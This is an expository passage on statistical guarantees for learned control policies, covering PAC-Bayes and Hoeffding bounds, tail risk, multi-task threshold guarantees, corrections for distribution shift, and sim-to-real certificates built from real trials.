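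Neural networks have continuous weights, so training chooses among infinitely many candidates and counting them is useless. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, used a theory that replaces the count with the distance between two probability distributions over policies. The developer fixes the first, P, in advance, and training produces the second, Q. The margin grows as Q moves further from P. Majumdar and colleagues trained obstacle-avoidance and grasping policies to minimise the resulting bound, and also flew a drone through new obstacle courses.

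In a recent form of this theory, the margin for scores between 0 and 1 is

√( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)] / (2(n − 1)) ),

where KL measures how far Q is from P. If P spreads its probability equally over 20 policies and Q puts everything on one of them, the KL term is ln 20. The guarantee for a score of 0.85 on 100 tasks is then about 0.63, a little worse than the union bound's 0.69. In return, the developer can train on the same tasks that support the guarantee.

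### Tighter bounds and bad tasks

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible spread of scores, so it is often too cautious. If each safety task is scored as a success or failure, 85 successes in 100 give a guaranteed success rate of about 0.74 under Hoeffding's inequality and 0.79 under an exact binomial calculation. A t-test, which estimates the spread from the scores, gives 0.80.

The t-test's extra precision comes from assuming that the average score is roughly normally distributed, which can be badly wrong in a small sample. If a policy succeeds on 90% of tasks and the developer has ten safety tasks, the policy will succeed on all ten 35% of the time. The scores then have no spread, so the t-test puts the lower bound at 100%, above the true rate. The bound is therefore wrong at least 35% of the time, when it is supposed to be wrong 10% of the time.

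Kostas and colleagues tested their algorithms on gridworlds and a simulated arm, and the t-test version exceeded its stated error rate when it had few tasks. This is a problem because developers with few tasks have the most reason to want a tighter bound. With many tasks, the normal approximation is usually good, but Hoeffding's margin is also small.

A policy can also have a high average but always fail on some tasks. The tail-risk version of the algorithm therefore replaces the average with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst 20%. This is less extreme than judging a policy by its single worst case.

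Guarantees about the tail need more data. One way to get them starts from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of scores can be from the true one. With 100 tasks and 90% confidence, the true share of tasks below any given score is at most 0.107 higher than the observed share. Suppose the worst 20 safety tasks all scored 0.5. In the worst case consistent with this, 10.7% of all tasks score 0 and the next 9.3% score 0.5, so the guaranteed CVaR is

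(0.107 × 0 + 0.093 × 0.5) / 0.20 ≈ 0.23.

For the worst 10% of tasks, the same method guarantees nothing at all, because all of them could score 0.

### Allowing for a limited number of rollouts

Many users care about how the policy will do in the one task they have. A company that puts a robot in its warehouse wants that robot to work there, and an average over warehouses is little comfort if it doesn't. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, therefore bound the probability that a new task is one where the policy performs well enough:

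S(B) = Pr_{M∼D}[ J_M(π) ≥ B ],

where B is a threshold that the user chooses, such as a success rate of 0.8.

Nobody observes J_M(π) directly, but as Schnitzer and colleagues point out, the analysis of Kostas and colleagues assumes that it is known exactly for each sampled task. This matters little for a guarantee about average performance, because a single rollout in each safety task gives a noisy score with the right mean, and Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to those scores. It matters a great deal for a guarantee about meeting a threshold, since ten successes in ten rollouts don't show that a task's success rate is above 0.8.

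The method first computes a lower bound J̃_i on the policy's true performance J_{M_i}(π) for each of n sampled tasks. Each bound exceeds the true value with probability at most β. With 100 rollouts and β = 0.0001, the policy must succeed at least 94 times for the bound to reach 0.8. With 1,000 rollouts, a success rate of about 85% is enough.

Next, let k be the number of tasks whose lower bound falls below B, and let Bin(n, p) be the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability p. The theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, S(B) is at least 1 − ε, where ε solves

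Pr[Bin(n − k, 1 − β) ≥ K] − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = Pr[Bin(n, ε) ≤ n − K].

K is the number of passing lower bounds that have to be correct. A larger K gives a stronger guarantee if the equation has a solution, but makes it more likely that too many bounds are wrong. The developer can try every K from 0 to n − k and keep the best result, and dividing δ by n + 1 accounts for this search.

Suppose 200 tasks all have lower bounds that reach B, with β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01. Setting K = 198 allows two of the bounds to be wrong. The probability that three or more are wrong is about 0.0000013, and δ/201 is about 0.0000498, so the left-hand side is about 0.0000485. The right-hand side is the probability of at most two bad tasks among 200, which equals this value when ε is about 0.07. A new task therefore meets the threshold with probability at least about 0.93. The equation has no solution for K = 199,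 because two or more wrong bounds are too likely, and K = 197 gives only 0.92.

For a threshold fixed in advance, a simpler argument gives a stronger guarantee. Let q be the probability that a randomly drawn task passes, meaning that its lower bound reaches B. A task passes either because the policy is good enough there or because its lower bound is wrong, so q ≤ S(B) + β. If q were below 0.977, then 200 passes in a row would have a probability below 1%. With 99% confidence, S(B) is therefore at least 0.977 − 0.0001. These are the highest guarantees that each method can give when every task passes:

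| Sampled tasks | Theorem | Simpler argument |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In both columns, more rollouts per task can help tasks to pass but can't raise these limits. Only more tasks can.

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the theorem in four environment families. In a gridworld, a policy could cross a left-hand bridge, where it slipped 20% to 30% of the time, or take a longer route over a right-hand bridge, where it slipped up to 20% of the time. Two simulated bodies, Cheetah and Walker, had to move with masses and sizes from about 0.4 to 2.7 times the usual values. In Zones, a robot followed instructions to visit some coloured areas and avoid others.

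For comparison, Schnitzer and colleagues estimated the true S(B) from ten million rollouts per environment. The guarantees used from 50 tasks with 100 rollouts each to 200 tasks with 1,000 rollouts each. In every environment, the guaranteed curves stayed below the true ones, as they should. Schnitzer and colleagues describe the guarantees as particularly tight where S(B) is high. That can't hold for the smallest samples, because with 50 tasks the guaranteed value is at most 0.80, even for a policy that meets the threshold on every possible task.

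The number of tasks needed doesn't grow with the complexity of the environment. An earlier method in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) had to build a finite-state model of each sampled environment. The newer method needs only rollouts, so it also works for continuous movement.

If a policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails within a task, repeated rollouts of that task add little evidence about performance on unseen tasks. With thirteen tasks and 100 rollouts of each, Hoeffding's margin at 90% confidence should then be 0.30, based on 13 observations, rather than the 0.03 obtained by counting all 1,300 rollouts separately. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports this problem in certifying automatic judges of language-model agents. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail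 together, and the method could certify nothing on a collection with only thirteen test tasks.

### What a shift costs

Both guarantees assume that test tasks come from the same distribution as the safety tasks. This assumption usually fails in the transfer from simulation to reality, which Schnitzer and colleagues leave to future work.

The simplest correction uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of tasks. A distance of 0.1 means that someone could turn one distribution into the other by moving 10% of the probability. In the worst case, it moves from tasks where the policy scores 1 to tasks where it scores 0, so for scores between 0 and 1,

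J_test(π) ≥ J_D(π) − TV(D, D_test).

The guarantee falls from 0.74 to 0.64 for one policy and from 0.69 to 0.59 for the best of 20. S(B) also falls by 0.10, from 0.93 to 0.83. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves an equivalent result for a method for deciding when to stop a long calculation.

Actual performance can come close to this worst case. In the earlier example, where the share of mazes with the cheese in the corner fell from 95% to 50%, the total variation distance is 0.45 and the mouse's success rate fell by 0.405.

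Other distances give different corrections for the same shift. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) bounds the extra loss by √(κ/2), where κ is the KL divergence of the test distribution from the training distribution. For the mouse, this bound is 0.64, which is looser. KL is also infinite if the test tasks include any task that training could never produce.

This correction is the same for every policy, so it doesn't help choose between them. With a total variation distance of 0.1, one policy's performance can fall by 0.1 while another's rises by 0.1, so even a true lead of 0.15 on the safety distribution could be reversed on the test tasks.

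### Penalising sensitive policies

Total variation also treats a tiny change in every task as a complete change. If every simulated floor has a friction of 0.50 and every real one has 0.51, the two distributions don't overlap and their distance is 1. The bound then gives no useful guarantee, though most policies would perform almost equally well on both.

The Wasserstein distance avoids this by measuring how far the tasks have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If this distance is at most ρ, and L(π) is the most that the policy's performance can change per unit of distance, then

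J_test(π) ≥ J_D(π) − L(π) · ρ.

The penalty now depends on the policy, so it can change which one the developer selects. Suppose two policies score 0.90 and 0.80 in validation, with sensitivities of 3 and 1. For ρ = 0.1, their guarantees are 0.60 and 0.70, so the developer would select the second policy. The first policy has the higher guarantee for any ρ below 0.05.

In *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, Herceg and Antunes (2026) combined this penalty with the PAC-Bayes margin. They note that earlier PAC-Bayes work on robots allowed for shift only by adding the same constant for every policy. In their example, a controller keeps a simple moving object near a target despite random disturbances. They trained one controller with ρ = 0.08 and another with no allowance for shift, then changed the average disturbance.

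The ordinary bound was false for every size of training set. The robust bound held, and the controller trained with it also had a lower cost on the shifted disturbances. However, Herceg and Antunes chose a shift within the radius they had assumed. The experiment therefore shows that the bound works when the assumption is right, which the proof already implies, but it doesn't show how to choose the radius.

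The method also applies only to linear systems whose dynamics are known, where L(π) is easy to calculate. A very small change in friction can make a walking robot fall when it would otherwise get a full score. L(π) may then be so large that the guarantee is useless for any realistic ρ.

Related guarantees also depend on assumptions about the size of the shift. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) bounds the probability that a system leaves a predicted region. The bound includes a term for shift that grows with the assumed Wasserstein radius and shrinks if the developer has prepared for larger disturbances of each sample. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes that the radius is limited and that only the inputs change, while the right answer for each input stays the same. A floor that became slippery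 without looking different would violate the second assumption.

*Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) selects among policies that have finished training in simulation by comparing their worst-case performance over all state distributions within a chosen KL distance k of the simulated one. To make this easy to compute, it replaces the KL limit with a stricter quadratic one. If a policy's scores across states have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the worst case for moderate k is then μ − σ√k.

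This favours policies whose performance varies less. With k = 0.09, a policy with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.30 has a worst case of 0.71, while one with a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.10 has a worst case of 0.73. With k = 0.01, the first policy has the better worst case, 0.77 compared with 0.75. The choice again depends on how large a shift the developer expects.

### Who knows the size of the shift?

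None of these methods supplies ρ or k. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) notes that without some link between the two distributions, it is extremely hard to prove anything about the new one.

Measuring the shift requires data from both the original and the new distribution. The estimator in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), for example, compares labelled samples from the two. But a developer who has a random sample of test tasks can run the policy on them instead of estimating the shift. A score of 0.85 on 100 safety tasks, minus 0.1 for an assumed shift, guarantees 0.64. The same score on 27 test tasks gives the same guarantee without any assumption about the shift.

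Checking the assumption takes nearly as many test tasks. A developer has to inspect 22 of them and find nothing unusual to conclude with 90% confidence that at most 10% of test tasks are of a visibly new kind. This still wouldn't reveal a change in something invisible, such as an object's weight.

Without test data, developers have to judge how large the shift might be. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) bases this estimate on historical data or experts' opinions about how much each feature might change. This is reasonable when the same kind of change has happened before, such as motor wear or seasonal demand, but much less so when a robot starts work in a new building. The stated confidence of 90% or 99% doesn't include the chance that the estimate is wrong.

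*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) replaces part of this judgement with measurement. With a stated confidence, it bounds the difference between a simulator's dynamics and the real system's in every state. The bound still relies on a limit on how quickly that difference can change between sampled states.

Developers can instead try to detect a shift after deployment. If a policy with a guaranteed average of 0.74 scores only 0.50 on its first 30 test tasks, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true average on such tasks below 0.70, so something has probably changed. However, this method detects a shift only after the policy has performed poorly, and a small shift may go undetected for a long time.

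*Available Guardrails* (2026) tested prediction systems that answer only when their certified accuracy is high enough and otherwise abstain. When the right answers changed for 2.5% of cases but the inputs looked the same, monitoring detected the change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. When 5% changed, recalibrating on fresh labels restored precision to 0.913, but the system answered about half as many cases as before. When 10% changed, it abstained on every case.

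### Guarantees that rest on real trials

Some recent methods avoid assuming a size for the shift by using simulation only to reduce the number of real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. In the basic form of this approach, the developer runs some trials in both settings from matching starting positions, and the estimate is

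average of all simulated scores + average of (real score − simulated score) over the matched trials.

The correction removes the simulator's bias on average. If the simulator overestimates performance by about the same amount each time, a few matched trials are enough to estimate that amount, and the developer can rely mostly on simulated trials. If the simulator's errors vary a lot, the simulated trials help little.

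*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) presents a method that does not require matched trials. A simulator helps determine how much to bet on the next real result, but only real results count as evidence. Chen and Weng contrast this method with certificates that are valid only if an assumed limit on the gap between simulation and reality is correct.

To test whether the true average is μ, the developer starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and updates it after each real score y_t:

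W_t = W_{t−1} · [1 + λ_t (y_t − μ)].

The developer must set the stake λ_t before the trial. If μ is the true average, the bets are fair, so the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If it reaches 20, the developer rejects μ with 95% confidence. The certificate consists of the values of μ that the developer has not rejected.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a robot succeeds more than half the time. With a cautious stake of λ = 1, each success multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and eight successes in a row bring it to 25.6. If a simulator predicts a success rate of 95%, the best stake is 1.8, each success multiplies the wealth by 1.9, and five in a row are enough. But one failure at that stake cuts the wealth to a tenth of its value instead of half. A bad simulator wastes trials, but it doesn't make the certificate false more often than promised.

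Chen and Weng use many simulators and shift weight towards those that predict the real results well. In tests on artificial data and real robots, their certificates were on average 52% narrower than those of earlier methods, and 32% narrower with at most 30 trials. The certificates remain valid even if the developer checks the result after every trial and stops at any point, which would invalidate an ordinary t-test.

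*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) applies the same kind of test to a policy that developers keep updating. A trusted policy already runs in the real environment, and each new candidate comes from a simulator. The method computes an upper bound on the candidate's real safety cost. This bound remains valid however often developers check it and over an unlimited number of updates. The simulator's quality affects only the number of real trials needed. Experiments on three benchmarks with deliberately inaccurate simulators confirmed the theory.

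A guarantee based on real trials covers the conditions in which those trials took place. Thirty trials in one warehouse can support a guarantee about a robot's performance in that warehouse, but they count as a single task toward a guarantee about warehouses in general.
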